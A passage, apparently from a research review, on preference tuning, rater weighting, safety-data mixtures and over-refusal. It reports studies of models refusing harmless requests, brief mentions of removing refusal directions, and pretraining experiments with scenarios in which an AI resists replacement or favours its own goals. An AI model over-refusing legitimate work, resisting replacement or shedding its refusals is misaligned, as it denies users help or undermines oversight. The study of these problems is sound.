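The panel model also saw each pair about ten times as often as the models trained on everyone, and its parameters moved about 15% further. To check whether the larger change explained its lead, Sana and colleagues retrained it for 2,200 steps, which reduced the change to 0.242%. It still ranked first and beat 2.44 of the other four answers on average. The size of the update is therefore unlikely to explain its lead. The check doesn't rule out repetition, because the retrained model still passed through its data about 12 times, and both models trained on small, repeated datasets beat both models trained on everyone.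 But the parameters of the model trained on the US sample moved furthest, and it still lost to the panel model, so repetition and update size can't explain the whole ranking.

Training a model on ratings from a random panel of 145 raters, for the same number of steps, would help separate these explanations. If it did as well as the model trained on the quota-matched panel, demographics would have little to do with the result. None of the five models provides this comparison.

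The smaller gain from weighting has a different problem, because weighted training divides each rater's weight by their number of comparisons and the unweighted baseline doesn't. The 52.0% therefore combines the effect of demographic weights with the effect of giving raters more equal influence. A model trained on everyone with equal weight per rater would separate the two. The panel and weighted models use the same normalization, so it can't explain the gap between them.

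Weighted training also rescales the weights within each batch so that they sum to 1, which makes their effects more equal when batches are small. If half the examples have a weight of 9 and half a weight of 1, the heavier half should supply 90% of the loss. In batches of two it supplies only 70%, because two examples from the same half each get a weight of 0.5, whichever half they come from. In batches of 32 it supplies about 89.6%, so the distortion is minor.

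### How much the test says about the US public

Only 56 of the 145 panelists were in the United States, and 27 were in the United Kingdom. Sana and colleagues accepted raters from outside the United States so they could fill the quotas. The panel had roughly the religious and educational makeup of US adults, but a British Christian with a degree might stand in for an American one. That substitution works only if people with the same recorded traits make similar judgments across countries, but the surveys of values described earlier found larger differences by country than by age, gender, education or income.

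The evaluation does differ from training, because the principles came from different people and the questions were new. But no member of the US public judged the answers. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and ranked the answers by how well they followed the principles. Its repeated rankings agreed well with one another, but this doesn't show that Americans would agree with them.

The judge also chose the longer answer slightly more often, in 53.7% of comparisons. Length alone would produce a 52.0% win rate only if the weighted model's answers were longer about three-quarters of the time. It couldn't produce the panel's 61.8% even if those answers were always longer.

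The advantage of weighting grew with model size, from 0.04 answers beaten at 1 billion parameters to 0.08 at 8 billion. The advantage of ordinary, unweighted tuning over the base model grew much more, from 0.06 to 0.44, so the larger model may have responded more to preference tuning of any kind. If so, the result need not conflict with the finding that large networks can ignore weights.

A later version of the paper, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second preference dataset and describes the benefit as dataset-dependent. The single panel still gives the best result on PRISM, but weighting is more competitive when selecting a panel would discard much higher-quality data. This trade-off is to be expected, and it makes the panel's large lead on PRISM a poor predictor of results on other datasets.

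### Training on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested a more extreme form of weighting, in which one group gets all the weight. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate five answers each to gender-related prompts. An uncensored language model wrote the answers, sometimes instructed to respond as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Raters therefore judged a wider range of views than most preference datasets offer.

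Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness (how well an answer recognizes the user's feelings), and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. Country had no significant effect on any of the five qualities rated.

Ali and colleagues then tuned seven open models on ratings from one group at a time, using equal numbers of ratings for the groups they compared. GPT-4o-mini scored the tuned models' answers from 0 to 1. Averaged across the seven models, training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 3.5 points lower than training on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 4.9 points higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 4.6 points higher with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'.

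The last two differences run opposite to the ratings. Conservative and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the original answers than liberal and White participants did, but training on their ratings produced less of it, according to GPT-4o-mini. One possible reason is that raters who already approve of most answers give the model less to correct. Another is that GPT-4o-mini recognizes emotional awareness in the forms that liberal and White raters prefer. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because members of the groups didn't judge the tuned models. For the same reason, it shows that the choice of raters changes a model's behavior, but not that each group would prefer the model trained on its own ratings.

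The group differences were small to begin with, and they didn't spread detectably from one quality to the other. Models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings had similar emotional awareness, and models trained on different groups' emotional awareness ratings had similar toxicity. But training on either quality improved the other. Tuning on everyone's emotional awareness ratings cut toxicity by about 15 points, compared with 24 points for tuning on toxicity ratings. Tuning on toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 6.8 points, compared with 8.3 points for tuning on emotional awareness ratings.

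### Keeping disagreement in the data

In Ali and colleagues' study, the method of combining conflicting ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. They compared five methods of combining the toxicity ratings, with about three raters per answer.

| Treatment of conflicting ratings | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 24.2 points |
| Average the ratings | 22.9 points |
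| Take the majority rating | 15.8 points |
| Pick one rater at random | 14.6 points |
| Keep only unanimous answers | 3.9 points |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Having roughly three times as many labels might explain part of that advantage, but averaging the ratings did almost as well with one label per answer, the same number as majority voting. Averaging preserves some information about how strongly people objected, which a majority vote discards. Requiring unanimity leaves fewer labels and even less of that information, since raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers.

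Weights on raters can have little effect if a later step reduces the ratings to a majority label. If one of three raters finds an answer toxic, doubling that rater's weight produces a tie, and a smaller increase leaves the majority unchanged. If the developer keeps the ratings separate or averages them, every increase has some effect.

Individuals also use rating scales differently. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) fitted a reward model to PRISM, then adjusted its predictions to each rater's habits, such as giving generally high scores or using only part of the scale. The method shrinks the estimates for raters with little data toward the average rater, much as multilevel regression does for small groups. Adjusting for each rater cut the error in predicting people's scores by 8.6% compared with using one adjustment for everybody. Of six recorded traits, only gender was statistically reliably related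 to these habits, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in one of these habits. Demographic weights would therefore not correct for most differences in how people use the scale.

The adjustment left accuracy on pairs at 68.3%, because stretching or shifting a rater's scale doesn't change which answer scores higher. The adjustment can still matter in reinforcement learning, which uses the size of the reward. In a small test by Raj, the tuned model's quality collapsed when training with unadjusted rewards moved it far enough from its starting point, but didn't collapse with adjusted rewards.

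### Correcting for the model's own drift

Even if the people and prompts stay the same, reinforcement learning moves the model's answers away from those the raters compared. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the resulting error decision-dependent because optimization determines which unfamiliar answers the reward model scores.

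Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to correct it with importance weights. If $\pi^1$ is the starting model and $\pi^i$ the current one, a comparison of two answers gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi^i(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi^i(y^- \mid x)}{\pi^1(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi^1(y^- \mid x)}.$$

The distribution of prompts and the raters' choice probabilities stay the same, so they cancel. The developer can calculate the remaining probabilities from the two models and so, unusually, doesn't have to estimate the weights. The method trains the language model for a while, refits the reward model to the original comparisons with new weights, and repeats. It needs no new answers or labels.

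On a summarization task, the method raised a small model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model's from 64.9% to 79.8%. Gains on a chatbot task were about 3 points. A larger reward model was used instead of people to label the comparisons and judge the results, so the experiments tested covariate shift without any change in values.

The weights may account for little of this gain. They can become very large because each answer's probability is a product over its tokens. If training makes every token in two 50-token answers 5% more likely, the weight is $1.05^{100}$, or about 131. To control the variance, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 131 into 1.005 and a million into 1.014. The reward model was therefore trained on almost equally weighted data.

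The method also changes the reinforcement learning penalty by making the latest model the reference after each round. In a single-run comparison, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Adding a reweighted reward model raised it to 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. The 1.1-point gain with two rounds is within the variation between runs, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of retraining the reward model. Using powers up to 0.03 made no consistent difference. The experiments are good evidence that the whole procedure works, but weak evidence that importance weighting is the reason.

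Full weights did help in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a very small reward model. That fits Shimodaira's result, since such a small model is misspecified.

### Moving to another preference dataset

Le and colleagues measured how well reward models transfer between datasets meant to capture the same quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. They didn't test reweighting, but their results show how large a shift the weights would have to correct. The table gives the accuracy of 8-billion-parameter Llama models trained on each dataset's original labels.

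| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Across helpfulness and harmlessness data and two model families, reward models trained on another dataset were on average 5.2 points less accurate than those trained on the target dataset. Based on the reported accuracies, the gap was 8.4 points for helpfulness but only 2.0 for harmlessness. In some cases, the model trained on another dataset was more accurate. For example, a Llama model trained on a dataset called RAIL chose the preferred answer in 96.5% of pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 89.3% for the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself.

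Reweighting raters could correct only part of these shortfalls. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, so their answers have limited overlap. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback, while humans labeled the other two helpfulness datasets. A developer could give more weight to HelpSteer3's shorter answers, but this wouldn't reproduce Anthropic Helpful's prompts or its raters' criteria.

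In their main experiments, Le and colleagues also found an accuracy gain that did not carry over to another dataset. They trained large reward models on labels from smaller ones. With ordinary training, the large Llama model was 3.1 points more accurate on Anthropic Harmless than the small model that had labeled its training data, but the two were equally accurate on RAIL. Penalizing changes to the model's internal features improved transfer in many cases. It reduced the average shortfall on other datasets from 6.4 points to 5.5, close to the 5.2-point shortfall with the original labels.

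None of these experiments weights raters to match one population and then tests the model on judgments from another. PRISM would allow such a test because it has census-matched samples from the United States and the United Kingdom. A developer could weight the raters outside those samples to match US adults, tune a model, and see how well it predicts the choices in each sample. If predictions improved for Americans but worsened for Britons, that would suggest the weights had captured a difference between the two publics. Equal improvement for both would suggest a more general cause, such as giving each rater an equal say.

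### Training for the worst-served group

A developer who doesn't know the future mix of users can train for the group that fares worst, as group DRO does for classifiers. Two methods brought this idea to preference tuning in 2024. MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, learns a reward $r_g$ for each group and solves

$$\max_\pi \min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big].$$

*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) explains that the method can infer the groups from the comparisons themselves. Group robust preference optimization, by Ramesh and colleagues, applies the same principle to the losses of methods such as DPO and gives more weight to groups with high losses.

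Both need a way to compare groups, and neither rewards nor losses are ideal for this. As noted earlier, comparisons can't show which group is worst off, and a high loss may reflect inconsistent raters. If a group splits evenly on every pair, its loss can't fall below 0.69, however good the model is. If another group's loss is 0.5 but could fall to 0.2, worst-group training would still concentrate on the first group, even once that group's loss can't fall any further.

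Regret avoids this by comparing each group's result with the best possible result for that group. The difference is 0 for the first group and 0.3 for the second. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies regret to uncertainty about the reward model, and argues that the worst-case value isn't always the right benchmark. The same reasoning seems to apply to groups, although a developer would have to estimate the best achievable result for each one.

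Small groups are also a problem, because a separate reward model for ten raters learns very little. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin-RLHF performs poorly when the worst-off group is a minority. Their alternative learns features that matter to all groups and uses them in each group's reward. This method, which applies the same principle as multilevel regression, improved win rates by up to 20%.

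*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) also uses the wider population to help with small groups, but by reweighting the small groups' comparisons. A comparison gets less weight when a minority rater's choice contradicts a reward model trained on everyone. This makes sense if most contradictions are mistakes, which is plausible when two answers are almost equally good. But pairs lose the most weight when the general model strongly favors the answer the minority rejected, and the minority may really differ on those pairs. In the bereavement example, a religious user's choice of the spiritual reply would lose weight because most people prefer the secular one.

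Other methods prepare for shifts that don't follow group lines. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* describes 2025 versions of DPO that minimize the worst loss over all distributions within a set distance of the training data. *TPO* (2026) combines protection against changes in labels, prompts and the mix of groups. In ordinary DPO, the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers can grow without limit, which makes group weights lose their effect in a model that fits its data perfectly. TPO's protection against label changes prevents this growth, so it might keep group weights effective for longer.

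*DARC* (2026) applies the worst-case idea when the model answers, without retraining it. The method scores several candidate answers by their average estimated preference, minus a penalty for how much the estimates vary. If the penalty is half the standard deviation, an answer with an average of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.05 scores about 0.63. It beats an answer with an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.30, which scores 0.55. A developer can change the penalty at any time, but the estimates have to capture real disagreement between users. If they come from a narrow pool of raters, a divisive answer may look safe.

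## Changing the share of safety data

Developers can't get the right share of refusals from population data, so they have to find it by experiment, testing the model on both harmful and harmless requests.

### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Training a model to refuse a harmful request links refusal to the whole request, including its harmless parts. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person asking for help making a fake testimonial video. A model trained to refuse this request associates refusal with the deception, but also with "create a video" and "Can you help me". The researchers call such harmless cues refusal triggers.

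Suppose a developer mixes 1,000 refusal examples with 20,000 ordinary ones, and the word "kill" appears in 100 of the refusals and 10 of the others. A model that relied on this word alone would learn to refuse 91% of requests containing it (100 of 110). With a tenth as many refusal examples, it would learn to refuse 50% (10 of 20). Adding refusal examples therefore makes the model more likely to refuse any request that contains the word. If most users who type "kill" are programmers trying to stop a process, most of those refusals are mistakes.

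Real models rely on more than one word, but Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest, so that a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 4% of these harmless requests before safety training and 100% after training on refusals alone. When it was trained with a loss weight of 0.2 on refusals and 0.8 on ordinary examples, it refused 71%. On looser paraphrases that no longer mentioned the cabinet, the rate fell to 96% for the model trained on refusals alone and 45% for the model trained on both.

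Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain the spread through the gradients, which determine how each example changes the model. Refusals tend to repeat the same phrases, and the gradients from harmful examples point in similar directions, so they add up. Gradients from ordinary examples are more scattered. Let $\bar g$ be the average gradient from harmful examples, and let $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{answer}}$ be the gradients that would teach the model to refuse or answer a harmless lookalike. A small step of size $\eta$ along the harmful examples' gradient changes the log-odds of refusing the lookalike, relative to answering it, by about

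$$\eta\,\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{answer}},\; \bar g \rangle.$$

In their measurements, $\bar g$ was more similar to $g_{\text{refuse}}$ than to $g_{\text{answer}}$, so this change is positive, and a larger share of refusals makes $\bar g$ a larger part of every update.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, found that refusal rates for harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes rose together during training. The gradients for the two kinds of prompt stayed highly similar throughout, so ordinary fine-tuning had apparently not taught the model to tell them apart. For a while, the model had about a 10% probability of refusing a question about how hurricanes form.

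### From early dose experiments to mixing ratios

In Bianchi and colleagues' 2023 experiments, as summarized by Lu and colleagues, making refusals about 5% of the training data was often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) cites these experiments and the 2023 paper on Meta's Llama 2 models as early evidence that too much safety tuning may cause over-refusal or reduce capability.

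Even a 5% share of safety data can make models refuse a noticeable share of harmless prompts. Lu and colleagues repeated the recipe on newer models with 1,000 refusals and 20,000 ordinary instructions. Models with 7 and 8 billion parameters resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) varied the share of safety data more directly while training a small Brazilian Portuguese model. They changed only the amount of general data, keeping the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers to harmless requests.

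| General data | Refusals as a share of the mix | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 16 of 16 | 11 of 34 |
| 40% | 51% | 15 of 16 | 3 of 34 |
| 50% | 42% | 14 of 16 | 2 of 34 |
| 60% | 34% | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

Over-refusal fell sharply even though every run trained on the same refusals, so the number of refusals alone doesn't determine how often a model refuses. The differences between the last three rows are too small to identify a best share. The runs with more general data were also longer, which may explain part of the improvement.

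A developer may want more refusals in the training data if someone will later train the model on other data. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models. Larger shares of safety data made the models safer before and after further fine-tuning, and the benefit after fine-tuning grew faster. The models gradually became less useful as the share rose, and very high shares brought no meaningful further gain in safety before fine-tuning. A share that seems excessive at release could therefore still help protect a model that customers will fine-tune.

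### When more safety data makes a model less safe

Fine-tuning on a harmless task, such as school mathematics, can weaken a model's refusals, so developers often mix in safety data. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) varied the share of safety data from 0% to 30%, using questions and answers that each model had generated itself. When Llama 3 was fine-tuned on mathematics problems alone, about 23% of its responses to one set of harmful prompts were harmful. This rate fell to 0.9% with a 10% share of safety data, but rose to 8.1% with a share near 30%.

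Fang and colleagues suggest that the extra data added noise. The difficult examples may instead have run out. The researchers aimed to take half the safety examples from questions the model had originally answered unsafely, but these usually made up less than 10% of the generated examples. A larger safety share could therefore have contained a smaller proportion of them.

The source of the safety data mattered even more. The table shows the average percentage of harmful responses after fine-tuning on five tasks. Wherever safety data was added, its share was 10%. BeaverTails and Aegis are publicly available safety datasets.

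| Safety data | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 6.3 | 16.4 | 45.5 |
| BeaverTails | 14.0 | 31.6 | 42.2 | 43.4 |
| Aegis | 2.5 | 3.6 | 11.8 | 12.8 |
| The model's own examples, with unsafe answers corrected | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10.7 | 13.7 |

BeaverTails made three of the four models less safe. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with much less data. Adding one randomly chosen BeaverTails example for every 100 task examples raised Llama 3's rate of unsafe responses from 20% to 59%, while the same amount of Aegis data lowered it to 7.5%. Both groups blame noisy or low-quality examples. If a safety dataset includes harmful answers, increasing its weight trains the model to give such answers.

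Removing bad examples helped, but the unsafe rate was still higher than with no safety data. It was 28% when Zhang and colleagues used only refusals of harmful requests from BeaverTails, balanced across types of harm. The rate fell to 14% when they chose refusals of requests on which the model's own response was furthest from a refusal. In a separate test where every example had the same one-sentence refusal, requests the model had previously answered unsafely improved safety more than requests it already refused.

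Fang and colleagues' results also show that such examples help. An average of 5.0% of Llama 3's responses were harmful when the researchers deleted the questions it had answered unsafely, and 0.6% when they kept those questions and corrected the answers.

A developer can lose safety examples by accident. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, had a model write its own refusals and kept only those that passed an automatic check. After a single attempt, 8,009 harmful prompts, about 20% of the total, had no usable refusal. Discarding these prompts, which may have been the hardest, would have given them a weight of zero. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the number to 79, although the researchers don't claim that this produced a better final model.

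### Which harmless examples to add

Two common tests of over-refusal are XSTest, which has 250 handwritten harmless prompts that look harmful, and OR-Bench, which has many more, generated automatically.

López-Ávila and colleagues' main experiment shows why safety results need such a test. They wanted Qwen3-8B, an open model, to refuse requests for political manipulation and still answer factual questions about politics. In one version, they trained it only on refusals of harmful political requests. Its refusals of new requests of this kind rose from 9% to 85%. Its unsafe responses on three general benchmarks fell from 26% to 0.1%, but its refusals on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. The drop in unsafe responses may therefore have come mostly from the model refusing anything that looked dangerous, rather than from learning about other harms. López-Ávila and colleagues acknowledge that they can't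 separate the two effects.

They then tried adding different harmless examples, starting from other sets of refusals. With about 5,000 general examples from an existing dataset, the model refused 15% of XSTest prompts. When they replaced the answers in those examples with the model's own answers that had passed an automatic check, refusals fell to 5% and unsafe responses increased modestly. The original answers had not gone through this check, so the improvement may be partly due to the check.

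Another approach added harmless counterparts of the harmful prompts, on the same topic but with a different intent. Adding about 5,000 of these cut wrong refusals of new harmless counterparts from 33% to 4%. Refusals of the harmful prompts in those pairs fell from 92% to 88%. The gap between the two refusal rates grew from 59 points to 84, so the model hadn't merely become more permissive. The test pairs came from a separate set of prompts but were generated by the same method, so the shift from training to testing was mild.

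Xue and colleagues compared matched and generic examples more directly. They turned the refusal triggers into 248 harmless training examples and used about 22,000 ordinary instructions as the generic set. The table shows the results for the uncensored Llama 3.

| Harmless training data | Harmful requests not refused (three benchmarks) | General questions refused | School math problems refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
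|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 83% | 5% | 0% | 17% |
| 22,000 ordinary instructions | 0.5% | 57% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 248 matched examples | 4.4% | 21% | 1% | 59% |

The matched examples worked far better and used about one-ninetieth as much data, but the model refused fewer harmful requests. Over-refusal remained above its original level in these results, although Xue and colleagues write that matched examples brought it below that level. They identified refusals by phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so the rates are approximate.

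In the "kill" example, doubling the ordinary data to 40,000 examples would add only 10 harmless uses of the word, and the model would still refuse 83% of requests containing it. Adding 100 harmless requests with the word would lower this to 48%. Matched examples help more because they supply harmless uses of the word, which were rare in the training data, while doubling mostly adds examples of requests the model already handles well. Similarly, Dixon and colleagues' toxicity classifier improved with added passages containing identity terms but not with random ones.

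Matched examples can also help models that already refuse too much. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless lookalikes. The share of difficult OR-Bench prompts it answered rose from 26% to 66%. Scores on two other tests, whose prompts came from datasets not used in training, rose by about 16 points each. The model's safety score stayed at 96% on one benchmark and fell from 99.8% to 97.9% on another. The OR-Bench figure rose to 77% with an added method that stops training updates from lookalikes following the refusal direction and separates lookalikes from harmful requests inside the model.

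Developers can find some gaps only by reading a model's mistakes. An earlier version of Menezes and colleagues' model refused to discuss helping a friend in crisis, even though general data made up almost half its training mix. The next version kept nearly the same proportion of general data but added helpful examples and repeated those about crises. Over-refusals fell from 8 to 4 of 34 test requests.

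### New languages and new kinds of output

A product launched in a new country has new users, who often write in a different language. If a harmful request is a direct translation of an English one, the right response stays the same, so this is mainly covariate shift. But some harms depend on local context, and translated English examples may miss them.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested how refusals carry over between 12 European languages. They started with Llama 3.1 models from which other developers had removed the tendency to refuse, then used DPO to teach them to prefer refusals. The languages were six high-resource ones, for which much training text exists, such as English and German, and six lower-resource ones, such as Polish and Latvian. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received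 harmful answers.

| Training data | Examples | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| High-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12, equally | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

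English safety examples alone removed most of the harmful answers in every language group. For the larger model, giving each language an equal share of the examples further cut the rate of harmful answers from 9.1% to 0.8% in lower-resource languages, and from 19.8% to 1.5% in Slovenian. But the balanced set was also 12 times as large as the English one, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the language mix.

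The smaller model did worse in lower-resource languages with balanced data than with English alone. Krasnodębska and colleagues describe balanced training as best for both sizes, but their results don't support this for the 8-billion-parameter model. Every request in their main safety test was harmful, so the test can't measure whether any data mix increased over-refusal.

These models may also have only had to recover an ability they once had. Researchers can often remove refusals by deleting one direction in a model's internal activations, and Wang and coauthors argued in 2025 that this direction works across languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) tested languages with less training text and found that directions from languages where the model was already fairly safe worked broadly in others, but directions from languages where it was very unsafe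 did not reliably change refusals in any language.

Other studies suggest that safety training transfers less well from high-resource languages. *LSR* (2026) cites an earlier finding that RLHF cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) concludes that safety training in high-resource languages doesn't transfer reliably to other languages without some examples in them.

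More safety examples may not be enough if the model barely understands the language. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a research review, reports that several studies identify limited pretraining data as the main obstacle. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that prompts in low-resource languages were only weakly connected to the model's internal representation of harm in English. That evidence is correlational, but it fits the review's explanation. In such cases, changing each language's share of the pretraining data may help more than translating refusals.

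Refusals can also fail to transfer when the requested output changes. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) studied models that can answer a question about an image in words or by drawing a box around an object. They asked, for example, which object would injure someone if it rolled off a conveyor belt. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B with safety examples in text form only, text refusals on one benchmark rose from 78% to 87%, but refusals fell from 10% to 2% when the same requests asked for a box.

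This meets the definition of brittle behavior because the model improved on the familiar format and got worse on the new one. The training mix also contained ordinary examples of drawing boxes, which may have taught the model to draw one regardless of the request. Adding refusals of requests for boxes, along with harmless examples in that format, raised the second figure to 97%. It also raised the refusal rate on a type of harm absent from training from 5% to 69%. Using models as agents on a computer involves a similar change of format.

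### Changing the target instead of the mixture

All these methods leave the model with a choice between answering and refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that this choice is a cause of brittleness. They asked OpenAI's o3 for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance. It gave full details when the question sounded technical and refused when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information.

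Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, rewards the safety of the answer rather than a correct guess about the user's intent. During reinforcement learning, each answer receives a reward of

$$r = h \times s,$$

where $s$ is a safety score from 0 to 1 and $h$ is a helpfulness score on the same scale. A dangerous answer with $s=0$ earns nothing, however helpful it is. If a bare refusal has $h=0.1$ and a safe general explanation has $h=0.6$, with $s=1$ for both, the explanation earns six times as much. Needless refusals therefore earn low rewards even if the developer adds no harmless lookalikes. Safe completions also vary more than stock refusals, so their gradients might be less likely to add up in a single direction, but the experiments didn't test this.

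Yuan and colleagues gave two otherwise identical models the same amount of safety training, one with refusals and the other with safe completions. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained on safe completions was safer on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, though its unsafe answers tended to be less severe.

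The new model's safe answers were also more helpful than the refusal-trained model's, scoring over 1 point higher on a 4-point scale when prompts were malicious. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice a higher one. Ratings from human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policies, are stronger evidence. On 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, they judged 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

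This comparison isolates the effect of the training target better than a comparison of o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. However, the test prompts came from the existing users of one product, and the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage would hold in a new language or on a task where the model acts instead of answering. A developer using safe completions also still has to choose the mixture of training prompts, and the quality of the scores depends on the models that assign them.

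## Adding examples of good conduct, and the move from chat to agent tasks

Refusals and safe completions show a model how to answer a request. They give it less guidance when it manages a company's email, reads that it will soon be replaced, and finds information it could use to prevent that. Developers have tried to cover such situations by adding examples of AI systems behaving well, some during pretraining and some afterward.

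### Documents about AI during pretraining

Tice and colleagues trained four main models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied only the text about AI. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included longer and higher-quality documents. One model used this text unchanged. Another used a filtered version, which replaced the roughly 9% of web text that the blocklist flagged. The other two used the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total and showed AI systems behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

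The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Tice and colleagues generated documents for 2,671 of the scenarios, roughly 2,800 of each kind per scenario. They generated none for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook.

All the models then received the same post-training, on about 2.15 million example conversations followed by DPO. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. For the figures after post-training, the test prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Two rows show additional models that received synthetic documents only at the very end of pretraining.

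| Text about AI | Covered scenarios, before post-training | Held-out scenarios, before | Covered scenarios, after | Held-out scenarios, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad conduct added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Bad conduct added at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |
| Good conduct added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
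| Good conduct added at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% | 9% |

Before post-training, adding examples of good conduct throughout pretraining cut the misaligned rate by 36 points on scenarios the examples covered and nearly as much, 34 points, on held-out ones. Filtering helped much less. Tice and colleagues point out that the added examples often show an AI considering the harmful action and then rejecting it, while the filtered model had seen hardly any examples of an AI facing such a choice. Combining filtering with good examples lowered the rate on covered scenarios further, to 4%, but most of that extra benefit disappeared after post-training.

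The model that had read about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining ended with a misaligned rate of 21%, compared with 34% for the unmodified model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target. The model that read such documents only at the end finished at 43%, which might mean that early exposure matters. But that model also saw about one-eleventh as many of them, so the comparison doesn't separate timing from amount. Tice and colleagues also have no clear explanation for why the misaligned rate of the model exposed throughout dropped early in the second stage of pretraining, when the share of bad examples hadn't changed. Limited resources restricted them to one training run per condition, so some of these differences may be chance.

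Post-training partly undid the gains from good examples. The misaligned rate of the model that received them at the end rose from 1% to 9% on covered scenarios, or to 15% without the prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless. Tice and colleagues blame a mismatch in topics. Their documents deal with deception and power-seeking, while the safety examples in post-training deal mostly with misuse, such as toxic text and requests for dangerous information. They didn't test this explanation by changing the safety examples. When they trained the finished models further on multiple-choice questions and Python programming, the misaligned rates stayed about the same. More training on unrelated topics therefore doesn't always erode the effect, though this extra stage used only about a fifth as much text as the example conversations.

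Adding the good examples also modestly lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability, from 49% to 45% when the documents appeared throughout pretraining and to 47% when they appeared only at the end.

### What a choice between two actions can show

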